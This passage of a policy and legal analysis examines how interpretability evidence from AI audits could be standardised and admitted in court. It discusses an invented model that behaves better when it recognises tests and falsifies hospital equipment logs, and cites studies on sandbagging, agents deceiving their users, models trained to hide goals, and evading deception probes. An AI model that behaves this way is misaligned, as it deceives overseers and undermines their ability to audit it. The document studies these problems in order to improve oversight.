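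Better tools have so far fixed only part of the problem. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) reduced false claims in descriptions of a model's activations by rewarding true statements and penalising false ones late in training. But their changes did not improve results on a test of whether the descriptions reveal that a misleading hint caused a wrong answer, which is close to what the invented auditor wants to know. A stronger reader may also need internal evidence less. In the same paper, Qwen3-8B identified a writer's native language better from descriptions of its own activations than from the writer's essay, but Opus 4.8 did much better than Qwen from the essay alone.

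### Human readers

There is less evidence about human auditors. In Taylor, Black and colleagues' *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), the auditors correctly classified one of five models at first and two of five later, and found evidence from probes hard to trust.

*Sparks of Explainability* (2025) describes an experiment closer to Yoo's control. In it, 1,150 people recruited online tried to predict the decisions of image classifiers. Some saw maps that highlighted eye-catching parts of each image but contained no information about the classifier. This group predicted the classifier's decisions less well than people who saw no explanation. The participants were not auditors, but the result suggests that irrelevant evidence can mislead people, not just language models.

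### Using mismatched evidence as a control

A common format would make intervention evidence easier to produce, attach to a report and cite. The experiment with policy passages suggests that citations could then increase without the conclusions improving. A standard therefore needs a test of whether readers can tell relevant evidence from irrelevant evidence, and the wrong-case package is a good model for that test.

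Suppose the organisers of the invented audit want to test its reviewers. They prepare a genuine package, containing the specification, the record of the run and the two counts, and a mismatched package in the same layout. If the mismatched package came from another model, software could reject it at once by its model hash, so the exercise would test the custody checks and not the reviewers.

A mismatch would be harder to detect if the auditor used the same model, layer and scenarios but a vector for something unrelated, such as formal writing. All the hashes would be valid, and misconduct might even rise, as it did with random vectors. To notice the problem, a reviewer would have to check how the auditor derived the vector and whether it relates to recognising tests.

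The organisers then give each package to 20 reviewers and ask whether it supports the claim that the model behaves better when it recognises a test. Suppose 18 of the 20 with the genuine package say yes. The value of their approval depends on the other group:

| Reviewers who accept the mismatched package | Acceptance rate for genuine ÷ rate for mismatched |
|---|---|
| 2 of 20 | 9.0 |
| 10 of 20 | 1.8 |
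| 16 of 20 | 1.1 |

In the first row, approval is good evidence that a package is relevant. In the last row, reviewers approve almost anything in the right format, so a regulator should give their approval very little weight. These ratios are rough because each group had only 20 reviewers, but an organisation could test an AI reviewer on hundreds of packages at low cost.

The reviewers should judge the claim and the evidence separately, because someone who already believes that the model behaves better in tests may answer yes whatever the package contains. The AI auditor had a similar problem, often describing a passage correctly while citing the wrong evidence. Asking reviewers which item supports the claim, and what result would have counted against it, would make such answers easier to detect.

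Reviewers who pass this test could miss a hidden flaw in a relevant experiment, so the auditor would still need the random vectors and positive controls.

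## Would a court admit the result?

Suppose a hospital sues the developer because the audited model falsified entries in the hospital's equipment logs. The hospital's lawyers want the auditor to testify that the model behaves better when it recognises a test, which would mean that the developer's published test results misled customers. In a US federal court, the judge decides whether the jury may hear this testimony. Under the Federal Rules of Evidence, the experiment has to be relevant, meaning that it makes a fact that matters to the case more or less probable. The auditor's files have to be authentic, and because the auditor would be giving an expert opinion, the method behind it has to be reliable.

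### Authenticating the files

Under Rule 901, the hospital needs only enough evidence for a reasonable jury to find that each file is what the hospital claims it is. For the output of a computer system, Rule 901(b)(9) lets a party do this by describing the system and showing that it "produces an accurate result". The auditor could explain how the software subtracted α*v* at layer 20 and stored the model's answers.

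Two rules that took effect in December 2017 allow written certificates to replace most of this testimony. Under Rule 902(13), a qualified person certifies that an electronic system generated a record and that the system produces accurate results. Under Rule 902(14), a qualified person certifies that copied data match the original, normally because their hashes are identical. The other side must get notice and a fair chance to challenge the certificate.

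| Item | Likely route | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Copy of the specification | Rule 902(14) | Whether the software ran this file |
| Run log and 1,000 answers | Rule 902(13) | Whether the answers contain misconduct |
| Weights with hash 7c1e…04 | Rule 902(14), or the developer's admission | Whether the hospital used this model |
| Counts of 10 and 45 | Testimony from the auditor | What the counts show |

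A party can satisfy Rule 901(b)(9) with much weaker proof than a reliability test would require, even though the rule uses the words "accurate result." A draft note in the *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (2026), by Judge Furman, who chairs the committee that drafts changes to these rules, explains that expert-like evidence from a machine must also meet the stricter reliability test. The legal scholar Edward Imwinkelried has called for abolishing Rule 901(b)(9), and *On the Potential Abrogation of Federal Rule of Evidence 901(b)(9)* examines that proposal using federal opinions from January 2020 to April 2026.

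The model's answers are probably not hearsay, which is a person's out-of-court statement offered as proof of what it asserts. Furman's committee considers the hearsay rule a poor fit for AI output because nobody can cross-examine a program. But a person wrote the auditor's report, so the hospital will normally have to call the auditor as a witness.

In a criminal prosecution, a substitute witness might not be allowed to present the auditor's work. The Supreme Court held in *Smith v. Arizona* (2024) that a forensic expert could not convey an absent analyst's findings to the jury as the basis for an opinion. According to Furman, most lower courts seem to read the decision as also barring the expert from relying on the absent analyst's report. If the specification is complete, a second auditor could avoid this problem by rerunning the experiment and testifying about the new run.

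### Reliability under Rule 702

Rule 702 governs expert testimony. The party calling the expert must show that it is more likely than not that the testimony will help the jury, rests on sufficient facts or data, comes from reliable methods, and applies those methods reliably to the case. Rulemakers added the "more likely than not" wording in 2023 because many courts had been leaving these questions to the jury.

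In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), a case about whether a morning sickness drug had caused birth defects, the Supreme Court listed five factors that judges may consider when assessing reliability.

| *Daubert* factor | What the auditor can show | Likely outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | Another expert with access can rerun the specification, and random vectors can test the explanation | Met for the rise in misconduct, unsettled for its cause |
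| Peer review | Researchers have published on steering, but nobody has reviewed this vector or these scenarios | Partly met |
| Error rate | No known rate for this kind of inference | Not met |
| Standards | The auditor can prove that the run followed a fixed procedure, but no recognised body sets one | Unsettled |
| General acceptance | Researchers accept that steering can change behaviour, but dispute what this reveals about the unmodified model | Met for the technique, not for the conclusion |

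The specification helps most with testing and standards. The developer's expert needs it to tell whether the auditor subtracted a fixed vector or projected the direction out, and to check whether the auditor followed the registered protocol. It does not help with general acceptance, because the scientific dispute is about how to interpret such experiments.

Expert testimony does not have to satisfy all five factors. The Court called the inquiry flexible in *Daubert*, and in *Kumho Tire v. Carmichael* (1999), a case about an expert on tyre failure, it allowed judges to choose the factors that suit the expert's field. The missing error rate would therefore not automatically exclude the auditor's testimony, but it is the gap the developer's lawyers would be most likely to attack.

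### Where an error rate could come from

The protocol described earlier has a false-positive rate of 1 in 21, but this covers only the comparison between *v* and 20 random vectors. A court would want to know how often auditors who use the method wrongly conclude that a model behaves well because it recognises tests. Measuring that error rate requires models for which the correct conclusion is already known.

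Fingerprint examiners faced the same question. Ulery and colleagues (2011) gave 169 examiners pairs of prints whose sources the researchers knew. The examiners wrongly declared a match in 0.1% of pairs from different people and wrongly ruled out a match in 7.5% of pairs from the same person.

An auditor could do something similar by training 20 models to behave well only when they recognise a test, and another 20 whose conduct does not depend on recognising one. Suppose the method gives the wrong answer for 3 of the second group. The measured false-positive rate is 15%, but with only 20 models the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 3% to 38%. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 5%, the auditor would need 59 such models without a single false positive:

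0.95⁵⁹ ≈ 0.048

Training 59 models is expensive but possible, since researchers have already built collections of about this size to test auditing tools. The developer's expert would certainly raise a harder objection, that the rate might not apply to the developer's model. Szablewski and colleagues found that the way researchers instil a behaviour affects how easily interpretability tools detect it.

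### The gap between the counts and the claim

Reliable data do not make every conclusion from them admissible. In *General Electric v. Joiner* (1997), the Supreme Court held that a judge may exclude an opinion when there is too wide a gap between the data and the conclusion. The hospital could offer any of these statements:

- "Subtracting α*v* raised misconduct from 10 cases to 45 in these 500 scenarios." A judge would probably admit this if it is relevant.
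- "The model behaves better because it recognises tests." This could go either way. It depends heavily on the controls, and random vectors alone produced about 35 cases.
- "The model misbehaves in 9% of real opportunities." A judge should exclude this, because the auditor never measured the unmodified model in real use.

The narrowest statement is the most reliable but the least useful to the hospital, which never used a model with α*v* subtracted. In *Four Corners Helicopters v. Turbomeca* (1992), a helicopter crash case, a federal appeals court explained that an experiment meant to recreate an event must take place under substantially similar conditions, but one that only illustrates a general principle need not. The hospital should therefore present the suppression experiment as evidence of how the model works, not as a reconstruction of what happened to its logs. Under Rule 403, the judge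 could still exclude the experiment if the risk of misleading the jury substantially outweighed its value as evidence.

State courts can be stricter than federal courts. California's attorney general enforces SB 53 through civil actions, and California courts require new scientific techniques to be generally accepted among scientists, under *People v. Kelly* (1976). Weak acceptance, which is one consideration among several in federal court, could be enough for a California court to exclude the auditor's conclusion.

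### Proposed Rule 707

Rule 702 applies to witnesses, so a party might be able to avoid it by presenting a printout of an AI system's conclusions without an expert, perhaps through a technician who ran the system but knows nothing about how it works. In August 2025, the Judicial Conference of the United States published a proposed Rule 707 to prevent this, in *Proposed Amendments to the Federal Rules of Appellate, Bankruptcy, Civil, and Criminal*. "Machine-generated evidence" offered without an expert would have to meet the requirements of Rule 702 if the same content from a human witness would count as expert testimony. The proposal exempted simple scientific instruments.

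The committee held two hearings and received more than 70 written comments, according to a meeting file from the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026). The Washington Legal Foundation (2026) objected that "machine-generated" covers technology that has nothing to do with AI, and that the rule would probably encourage parties to offer unreliable evidence. Commenters disagreed about whether the loophole mattered in practice. One witness had found no case by January 2026 in which a party tried to present a generative AI system's conclusions without an expert, according to testimony in a hearing packet from U.S. Courts (2026). The American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association replied that parties already present AI evidence without experts, especially in criminal cases.

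In May 2026, the committee discussed a redraft that differs from the published version in several ways:

| | Published, August 2025 | Redraft, May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Covers | "Machine-generated evidence" | Products of "artificial intelligence", with a definition from a 2020 statute |
| Expert to explain the system | Not required if other proof satisfies Rule 702 | Ordinarily required, with exceptions in "exceptional circumstances" |
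| Notice to the other side | No provision | Reasonable notice required |
| Exemption | Simple scientific instruments | Facts that a judge may accept without proof |

The committee declined to send the redraft out for comment and decided to consult technical experts in the autumn. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated that more than three years would pass before any version could take effect.

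That consultation took place in Boston on October 15. Lawyers for Civil Justice (LCJ), a coalition of companies and defence lawyers, had suggested questions for it in *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee*, including whether anyone can properly test AI evidence at trial without an expert to cross-examine. Brinsa (2026) recounts in *Proof Is Becoming a Subscription* that the meeting opened with a panel on deepfakes. Rule 707 remains a draft, and Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the wider AI project. The committee's parent body next meets on January 5, 2027, according to PRIA's *Evidence Rules Advisors Schedule Boston October Gathering* (2026).

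The deepfake proposal, draft Rule 901(c), could also affect an audit. A developer that accused the auditor of inventing the 500 transcripts with a language model would first need some real evidence of fabrication. The hospital would then have to persuade the judge that the transcripts were more likely than not authentic, a higher standard than usual. According to Brinsa, the committee's reporter has suggested that judges consider warning signs such as gaps in the chain of custody, inconsistent timestamps and a missing original file. A signed manifest and a complete handling log would address most of these concerns. The committee has not approved the draft, and only 15 of the 931 federal judges who responded to a survey reported a deepfake challenge.

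### Is the experiment a "product of artificial intelligence"?

The redraft defines artificial intelligence as a machine-based system that can "make predictions, recommendations or decisions influencing real or virtual environments" for objectives that humans set. The audited model fits this definition, so its 500 answers are products of AI. But the draft rule applies only to content that would count as expert testimony if a human gave it. A false log entry by the model is not an expert opinion. The hospital offers it as an example of what the model did, just as it might offer a false entry by an employee.

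The grading is a closer call, because if another language model decided which answers contained misconduct, its 45 verdicts are judgements that a human expert might otherwise have made. The same is true of a tool's English descriptions of activations. As long as the auditor testifies and explains these tools, Rule 702 governs, and according to the draft note, judges will examine an expert's reliance on AI under that rule.

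Rule 707 would apply if no suitable witness testified. Suppose the developer responded to the lawsuit with a report from an automated auditing agent that had found no hidden behaviour, and its only witness was the employee who had started the agent. Under the redraft, the developer would ordinarily need an expert or, failing that, other proof, such as convincing validation tests with a low error rate.

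A judge might also read the rule more broadly and treat the whole experiment, including the counts, as the product of an AI system. The hospital would then have to explain how the audited model reliably produced its answers, which nobody can do in full. The draft note advises judges to reject most evidence from a process that nobody can explain, unless validation studies show that it works. Rejecting the experiment for that reason would be strange, because it does not depend on the model being reliable, just as an engineer can give sound evidence about a faulty brake. Limiting the rule to AI output that a party offers as a correct conclusion would avoid the problem.

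The note is only a draft, but it is a useful guide to what judges may want to know. It directs them to consider what records a system keeps, whether others can reproduce its output, and whether the opposing party and independent evaluators have access to the system. A specification with its run log provides good records, but reproduction and access depend on the developer.

### TrueAllele and secret source code

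Courts have dealt with secret software for years in disputes over TrueAllele, a Cybergenetics program that analyses mixtures of several people's DNA. It calculates how much more probable the DNA data are if the suspect contributed to the mixture than if an unrelated person did. Defendants have asked for the source code, but Cybergenetics has resisted, calling it a trade secret. Of six prominent rulings, four favoured the company.

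| Case | Result |
|---|---|
| *Commonwealth v. Foley* (Pennsylvania, 2012) | Court upheld use of the results without the code |
| *People v. Superior Court (Chubbs)* (California, 2015) | Court overturned an order to disclose the code |
| *State v. Simmer* (Nebraska, 2019) | Court upheld use of the results without independent review of the code |
| *State v. Pickett* (New Jersey, 2021) | Court ordered disclosure under a protective order |
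| *United States v. Ellis* (federal court in Pennsylvania, 2021) | Court ordered disclosure |
| *People v. Wakefield* (New York, 2022) | Court upheld use of the results without the code |

This is not a complete count, since many trial judges decide such requests without publishing an opinion.

*Simmer* is the most useful comparison because Nebraska follows *Daubert*. The defendant, convicted of murder, argued that TrueAllele could not pass the *Daubert* test until an independent expert had examined its source code, because otherwise nobody outside the company could know whether the program did what its published descriptions said. The Nebraska Supreme Court upheld the trial judge's decision to admit the results. Scientists had tested the program on DNA mixtures with known contributors and published validation studies in peer-reviewed journals, so they could measure its performance without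 reading the code. The court reviewed the decision only for an abuse of discretion, so another judge could decide differently on similar evidence.

Validation can miss things that a reader of the code would find. In 2016, Judge Valerie Caproni, who now sits on the advisory committee, ordered disclosure of the code for a similar program that New York City's crime laboratory had developed. A defence expert found that it discarded some data in a way the laboratory had not publicly described, although the city maintained that the program's results were sound. The batching fault described earlier, in which only 10 of 500 scenarios received the subtraction, is also easier to find by reading the code than by checking the final count.

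An AI audit usually has the opposite pattern of secrecy. TrueAllele's code was secret, but scientists could test the program on known samples. In the invented audit, the specification can be open to both sides, but the model stays closed and nobody has validated the method. *Simmer* therefore gives the hospital little help, because its reasoning suggests that a court may excuse secrecy when there is good evidence of accuracy, and the auditor doesn't have that evidence yet.

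It also matters which side offers the evidence. If the hospital offers the experiment, the developer has little basis to object that the model is secret, since it can rerun the specification on its own computers. If the developer offers an internal experiment to show that its model is safe, the hospital can read the specification but cannot run it, like the TrueAllele defendants. Its expert could then criticise the experiment but not test an alternative explanation. In civil cases, Federal Rule of Civil Procedure 26(c) lets a judge address this by ordering disclosure of trade secrets on restricted terms. The expert might work on a sealed computer at the developer's office, or submit new specifications to an enclave that holds the weights.

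### Agencies and European courts

US agencies admit evidence more freely and weigh it afterwards. In formal hearings under the Administrative Procedure Act, "any oral or documentary evidence may be received", though agencies must exclude irrelevant or repetitious material. The final decision must rest on reliable, probative and substantial evidence. In *Richardson v. Perales* (1971), the Supreme Court allowed an agency to deny disability benefits based on doctors' written reports, even though the doctors had not testified. The claimant could have called them for questioning but did not.

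An agency could therefore receive the auditor's report without the auditor appearing in person. But some agencies also test evidence for reliability. The Federal Trade Commission, which brings cases over deceptive claims, excludes unreliable evidence under its own hearing rules. Getting the commission to consider the 45 cases would still be easier than getting them before a jury, because the commission's decision-makers are specialists who can discount weak evidence in a written decision.

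EU courts have no equivalent of *Daubert*. In *Dalmine v Commission* (2007), a cartel case, a steel-tube maker objected to a document from an anonymous source. The Court of Justice answered that judges evaluate evidence freely, based on its reliability. A judge in such a system would probably consider the auditor's experiment and decide how much it proves. The missing error rate and the 35 cases from random vectors would reduce its weight, perhaps to almost nothing, but would not make it inadmissible.

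The European Commission also has less need to rely on a private auditor. Article 92 of the AI Act lets it evaluate general-purpose models itself and request access to them through programming interfaces or other technical means, including source code. It could have its own experts run the auditor's specification.

European courts do exclude evidence when using it would be unfair. In *Steffensen* (2003), a German food manufacturer had lost the chance to get a second analysis of samples that inspectors had taken from shops. The Court of Justice held that the national court must exclude the inspectors' results if admitting them would deny the manufacturer a fair hearing. By analogy, a developer could object if it received the count of 45 but not the vector, the scenarios or the grading rules, because it could not run a second analysis. Giving it the full specification would remove most of that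 objection.

Secrecy may also be riskier for a developer in Europe. The EU's new Product Liability Directive covers software, including AI systems, and applies to products that reach the market after December 9, 2026. It compensates individuals, so a patient could use it but the hospital could not. Once a claimant has presented a plausible case, a court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets. If the manufacturer refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective unless the manufacturer proves otherwise. A developer that refused an order to let the patient's expert run a specification on its model could therefore lose on whether the product was defective, even though the experiment might not have settled that question.

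## What would a usable standard contain, and who could adopt it?

An auditor's experiment would be easier for a judge, a regulator or a customer to assess if it followed an agreed standard. Seth and Sankarapu make the most concrete proposal. They want evaluators who already test models under voluntary agreements to add evidence from inside the model, and they describe a pilot in enough detail for two independent laboratories to run it the same way.

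### A six-part pilot

1. **Claim.** The developer claims that the model reliably does something in a stated context, such as refusing detailed requests for help with biological weapons. The verifier must be able to check the claim on test cases that the developer does not control.
2. **Evidence.** Besides ordinary refusal rates, the developer supplies a probe that predicts whether a prompt calls for the behaviour, a patching result that identifies components whose removal sharply reduces it, and a comparison showing that the probe's direction or the components' role emerged during safety training.
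3. **Floors.** Before the evaluation, the verifier or another independent body sets minimum results. The two sides may agree on stricter ones but not on lower ones.
4. **Sealed reproduction.** The verifier repeats each line of evidence in a trusted execution environment, using the developer's published code, and logs any deviation.
5. **Compute cap.** The budget is fixed in advance, for example at one day on an H100 GPU. The developer's costs can't creep up, and the verifier can't keep searching until something fails.
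6. **Publication.** The verifier publishes a structured report whether the evidence reproduced fully, partly or not at all.

The first part is narrower than the argument for it. Seth and Sankarapu worry most about claims that a model has no hidden objective, but the pilot covers only claims that someone can check case by case. Refusal is a sensible place to start because the verifier can compare the internal evidence with what the model does. Success with refusal would not show that the same methods can rule out a hidden objective.

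Seth and Sankarapu consider probes and smaller patching experiments feasible today on models of 7 to 70 billion parameters. They call it aspirational to run full patching on models of 405 billion parameters or more, or to compare a model with its version from before safety training. The size limit already looks dated, since Asad and Grunseid ran a 229-billion-parameter model in a GPU enclave at nearly full speed. The comparison is harder to arrange because developers are reluctant to share the earlier model. Many closed models would therefore lack one of the three required lines of evidence.

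The compute cap could also weaken the experiment. The protocol for the invented audit needs 66,000 answers, one for each of 3,000 scenarios under each of 22 conditions. If every answer reached 2,000 tokens, a 9-billion-parameter model generating one answer at a time at 127 tokens a second would take 12 days. Processing answers in batches would be much faster, but an auditor near the limit would still be tempted to drop the random vectors, which account for most of the computation. It would be better to set the cap after counting the necessary controls.

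Seth and Sankarapu imagine that by 2028, a developer's submission under Article 55 of the EU AI Act could include a machine-readable certificate from a 72-hour audit. The certificate would contain the probe's score, the size of the ablation effect and a hash from the enclave. Software could check it in seconds. But if the invented audit produced a certificate with only that information, a regulator would not learn that random vectors led to about 35 cases of misconduct.

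### Testing the floors

The minimum AUROC for the probe is 0.95. AUROC is the chance that the probe gives a randomly chosen positive case, such as a deceptive answer, a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. Seth and Sankarapu base the minimum on experiments in which probes for strategic deception had AUROCs between 0.96 and 0.999 and caught 95% to 99% of deceptive answers at a 1% false-positive rate.

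Even those results would produce mostly false alarms if deception were rare. Suppose a model gives 100,000 answers and 1 in 1,000 is deceptive. A probe that catches 95% of the 100 deceptive answers raises 95 correct alarms. It also flags 1% of the 99,900 honest answers, which adds 999 false ones:

95 ÷ (95 + 999) ≈ 9%

So about one alarm in 11 or 12 is right. That may be good enough if a person reviews each alarm, but not if a regulator treats an alarm as a finding of deception.

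A high AUROC doesn't guarantee a 95% catch rate either. In *AgentDecept*, Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026) put AI agents under pressure during everyday tasks such as returning a purchase, then compared the agents' reports with their actions. A probe for false statements had an AUROC of 0.979, well above the floor. With the threshold set for 1% false positives, it caught only 18.9% of the deceptive runs. At 2% it caught 56.8%, and at 5% it caught all of them.

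| Share of answers that are deceptive | Correct alarms if the probe catches 95% | Correct alarms if it catches 19% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 4 | 97% | 86% |
| 1 in 100 | 49% | 16% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 9% | 2% |

All figures assume a 1% false-positive rate. The first row is plausible, since Zhang and colleagues judged about 25% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's runs under pressure deceptive. They found no deceptive runs among 472 for Claude Opus 5.

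Their probe results come from only 37 deceptive runs, and the probe read the activations of a different model as that model processed transcripts of the agents' work. They also counted false positives per turn. Runs averaged 16 turns, so at a 1% false positive rate per turn, about 15% of honest runs would contain at least one false alarm if the alarms were independent. A standard therefore has to specify whether its false positive rate is per turn or per run.

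The choice of test cases can matter more than the minimum score. In *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026), a detector scored between 0.90 and 1.00 when the model was instructed to deceive, but between 0.53 and 0.72 when it deceived without being instructed to. A developer could therefore pass by testing only instructed deception.

Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, trained probes on about 153,000 transcripts and reached 0.987 on agents that were following instructions to pursue a hidden side task. They also trained a model to promote a fictional cloud company to enterprise customers and to deny doing so. At a threshold set for 2% false positives, the probe caught 94% of the denials in enterprise accounts and 2% of the same denials in free accounts. They suggest that the model may not represent itself as having the goal in free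 accounts, so the probe may be working properly, but an auditor who tested only those accounts would miss the goal.

This is a good reason to set a separate floor for each kind of claim. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) compares 2,000 probes and recommends matching each one to a specific threat. Doing so raised the score on one dataset from 0.374 to 0.697, a large gain but still well below 0.95.

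The second floor is an ablation effect of at least 1.5 standard deviations "of the refusal-rate distribution". Seth and Sankarapu don't specify which distribution they mean. Applied to misconduct in the invented audit, the floor gives different verdicts depending on the answer:

| Variation between | Standard deviation | Effect | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single scenarios, each scored 0 or 1 | 14 points | 7 points, or 0.5 SD | Fail |
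| Repeated runs of 500 scenarios | 0.6 points | 7 points, or 11 SD | Pass |
| Random vectors (an invented figure) | 1.5 points | 2 points above their average, or 1.3 SD | Fail |

The third reading is the most useful, because it compares *v* with other disturbances of the same size.

The last floor requires the before-and-after comparison to show a change greater than zero. This floor needs a margin, because if safety training had changed nothing, measurement noise alone would produce a positive number about half the time.

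### Rules that people can revise

Lan and colleagues describe how a research community could set the thresholds, but do not propose any themselves. Their protocol has three layers, shown here with invented examples.

| Layer | What it does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Community rules | People propose, debate and revise minimum requirements | "Compare any steering vector with random ones" |
| Schema | Turns the rules into defined fields | Number of random vectors, and how the auditor drew them |
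| Machine-readable protocol | Lets software check a submission | A script rejects a file with fewer than 20 random vectors |

Each rule would have its own page, where researchers would argue for or against it and link to experiments that support their case. If a later study found a flaw in a recommended test, researchers could change the rule at once instead of waiting for the next official edition.

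Continuous revision suits a young field, but a regulator needs to know which rules applied on the day of the audit. The standard could use version numbers, as software projects do. The auditor would name the version in the deposited protocol, and later changes would apply only to later audits.

Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, would add a requirement that any paper making a causal claim list the assumptions the claim depends on, test or stress at least one of them, and explain how the conclusion changes if one fails. For activation patching, one assumption is that the patch does not switch on a dormant pathway, and the size of the effect can't show whether that is true.

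Lin and Liu examined the main text of ten papers. None had a dedicated section on such assumptions, although six discussed them in part. In a larger sample of 30, two people used the abstracts and basic details to judge how fully each paper disclosed its assumptions, and they agreed only 57% of the time. A standard with a separate field for each assumption would at least make omissions obvious.

### What happened with MIAME

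Biologists have tried something similar for microarrays, which measure the activity of thousands of genes at once. Microarray results are hard to interpret without details of the samples and the data processing. In 2001, a society of microarray researchers published Minimum Information About a Microarray Experiment (MIAME), a list of what others need to interpret a study. Lan and colleagues cite it as a precedent for their proposal.

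Journals did much to spread MIAME. The Nature journals made it mandatory in 2002 and required researchers to deposit their data in a public repository, according to *How Can Microarrays Unlock Asthma?* Other journals were more cautious. *On the MIAME Standards and Central Repositories of Microarray Data* (Oliver, 2003) announced that one genomics journal would require MIAME, except where a microarray only picked out a few genes for closer study, but would be less strict about deposits. In an open letter a year later, *Submission of Microarray Data to Public Repositories* (Ball, Brazma and colleagues, 2004), the society was still pressing all journals to require deposits. *Minimum Information About a Microarray Experiment (MIAME)* (Brazma, 2009) reports that by 2009 most scientific journals had made MIAME a condition of publication. By then, researchers had also copied the idea for many other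 technologies.

Compliance was much lower than adoption. *Who Shares?* looked for deposits from 11,603 microarray studies and found them for 2,901 (25%). That is probably an underestimate, because it counts only deposits that cite the published paper. The share rose every year, but a 2014 review, *A Critical Evaluation of microRNA Biomarkers in Non-Neoplastic Disease*, found deposits for only 10 of 45 studies (22%) in its field. Deposited data were often nearly complete. In *NeuroTransDB*, Alzheimer's datasets in one repository clustered around 4 out of 5 on a compliance score.

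Full compliance with the guidelines would still have left a gap because, as *Comparative meta-analysis of transcriptomic studies in spinal muscular atrophy* points out, they ask for methods but don't specify which results to present or in what form. The meta-analysis reanalysed six studies and found that the original papers had directly named only four of the genes in its top-ten lists.

An AI standard could avoid some of these problems. A repository could automatically reject incomplete files, and the standard could require auditors to report the count for every control, not just the result they found most interesting. The standard would also need someone who can reject work, as journals can.

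### A minimum evidence package

The table below assembles a minimum package for the invented audit.

| Item | Failure it guards against | Who supplies it |
|---|---|---|
| Claim, with its scope | A reader applies the 45 cases to ordinary use | Auditor |
| Dated protocol | The auditor reports the best of 320 runs | Auditor, with a copy at an outside body |
| Specification with all eleven fields | Nobody can tell which change the software made | Auditor, with the model hash from the developer |
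| Origin of *v* | *v* reflects the length or subject of the prompts | Auditor |
| Signed manifest and handling log | Someone alters a file or drops a failed run | Auditor, and the developer if its servers ran the experiment |
| Evidence of the run | The run never took place | Second auditor or enclave operator |
| Answers, counts and grading rules | The grader counts harmless conduct as misconduct | Auditor |
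| Results for random vectors, a positive control and ordinary tasks | Any disturbance has the same effect, or the method cannot detect one | Auditor |
| Assumptions, each with a test or a possible refutation | A reader mistakes an effect for an explanation | Auditor |
| Statement about the deployed model | Customers use a different model | Developer |
| List of withheld items | Readers don't know what is missing | Whoever withholds them |

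If the package includes a probe, the auditor should report its catch rate at a stated false-positive rate and how often the behaviour is expected to occur. If the auditor finds no effect, they should report the smallest effect the test could have detected.

Software can check the hashes, the dates and the number of random vectors. A person has to judge whether the prompts used to compute *v* were well matched and whether the claim goes beyond the evidence. The developer supplies only a few items, but an audit of a closed model requires them. If the developer refuses to supply any of them, the auditor could name the missing items in the report, making the refusal part of the public record.

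### Who could adopt it

Four organisations are natural candidates to issue such a standard. CEN-CENELEC JTC 21, a joint committee of two European standards bodies, drafts standards to support the EU AI Act's rules for high-risk systems. ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42 is the main international committee on AI standards. Its best-known standard, ISO/IEC 42001, covers how organisations manage their AI work, but not how to test a model's internals. In the United States, NIST publishes voluntary guidance. The Frontier Model Forum is an industry group that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023.

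Seth and Sankarapu classify NIST's AI Risk Management Framework and its companion for generative AI as assuming behavioural evidence only, though they relied on secondary sources for both. It is unclear whether any of the four organisations is working on a standard for internal interventions.

Developers are trying to influence what the standards contain. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) recommends that standards require evaluators to describe the claim, the tasks, the tested system, the budget, how they drew out the model's abilities, and how they checked that the result was valid. These are good requirements, and several match items in the package above, but none mentions activations or interventions. OpenAI also explicitly leaves open how third parties should evaluate claims about misalignment.

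One of OpenAI's own examples shows where an intervention would help. Apollo Research tested whether GPT-5.5 would deliberately underperform when high scores might block its release. The model answered correctly, but in 52% of samples its reasoning showed at least moderate signs that it suspected an alignment test, versus none in a comparison condition. Under OpenAI's list, an evaluator would report that suspicion. An evaluator with white-box access could also suppress it and see whether the answers changed.

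Contracts are probably the quickest route to adoption, because a developer and an embedded assessor could agree to use the package in their next assessment without waiting for a committee. Lin and Liu want the main machine-learning conferences to add assumption disclosure to their submission checklists, which would give researchers practice before regulators asked for it. Once several developers had used the package, the European Commission could reasonably treat it as part of the state of the art under the Code of Practice, without endorsing a particular method of interpretation.

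### Is it too early?

Methods change quickly, and a premature standard could tie auditors to a bad method. Lan and colleagues reply that general techniques such as patching and steering are likely to last even if particular tools do not. They also say that nobody should trust an auditing system until people have tested and refined it in practice. They answer the complaint that standards restrict researchers by saying that the rules should be minimal and that the community should remove any it can't justify.

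These replies support record-keeping more strongly than they support thresholds. An auditor can record α, the seed and the failed runs without knowing which method is best, and the records will help researchers find out which methods succeed. The evidence on probes does not yet support a single pass mark. Seth and Sankarapu themselves keep the pilot voluntary. They would substantially revise their position if pilots over the next two or three years showed that internal evidence distinguishes aligned from misaligned models no better than good behavioural tests do.

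### False rigour

A complete file can make a weak experiment look strong. Seth and Sankarapu regard this as the most serious objection to their proposal, and they answer it by requiring three lines of evidence that should agree. Agreement doesn't help if all three rely on the same badly matched prompts.

Training can also distort a probe's readings. In Taylor and colleagues' sandbagging game, the team that prepared the models gave two of them harmless habits, such as overusing double negatives, that set off the deception probes. The auditors found these false alarms hard to correct for. A developer who wanted to hide a model's deception might train it not to set off the probe that auditors are expected to use.

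Automated checks have a similar weakness. Lan and colleagues built a small tool that uses a language model to check an explanation of a circuit for evidence on ten points. Their example passed eight and failed two, one for not testing several random seeds. The tool can detect that a seed test is missing, but it can't verify that a test described in the text was run. Lan and colleagues therefore want auditors to treat compliance as one consideration among many. Giving reviewers the mismatched packages described earlier would show whether they treat it that way.

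### Cost, confidentiality and misuse

A day on a GPU costs very little next to an audit fee of $300,000 or more. Staff time is the larger expense, especially for building positive controls and negotiating access. A proportionate standard would require the full package only for claims that behavioural tests can't settle. Seth and Sankarapu warn that the organisations best placed to do this work are mostly American and British, and they suggest public-interest funding and a wider pool of verifiers.

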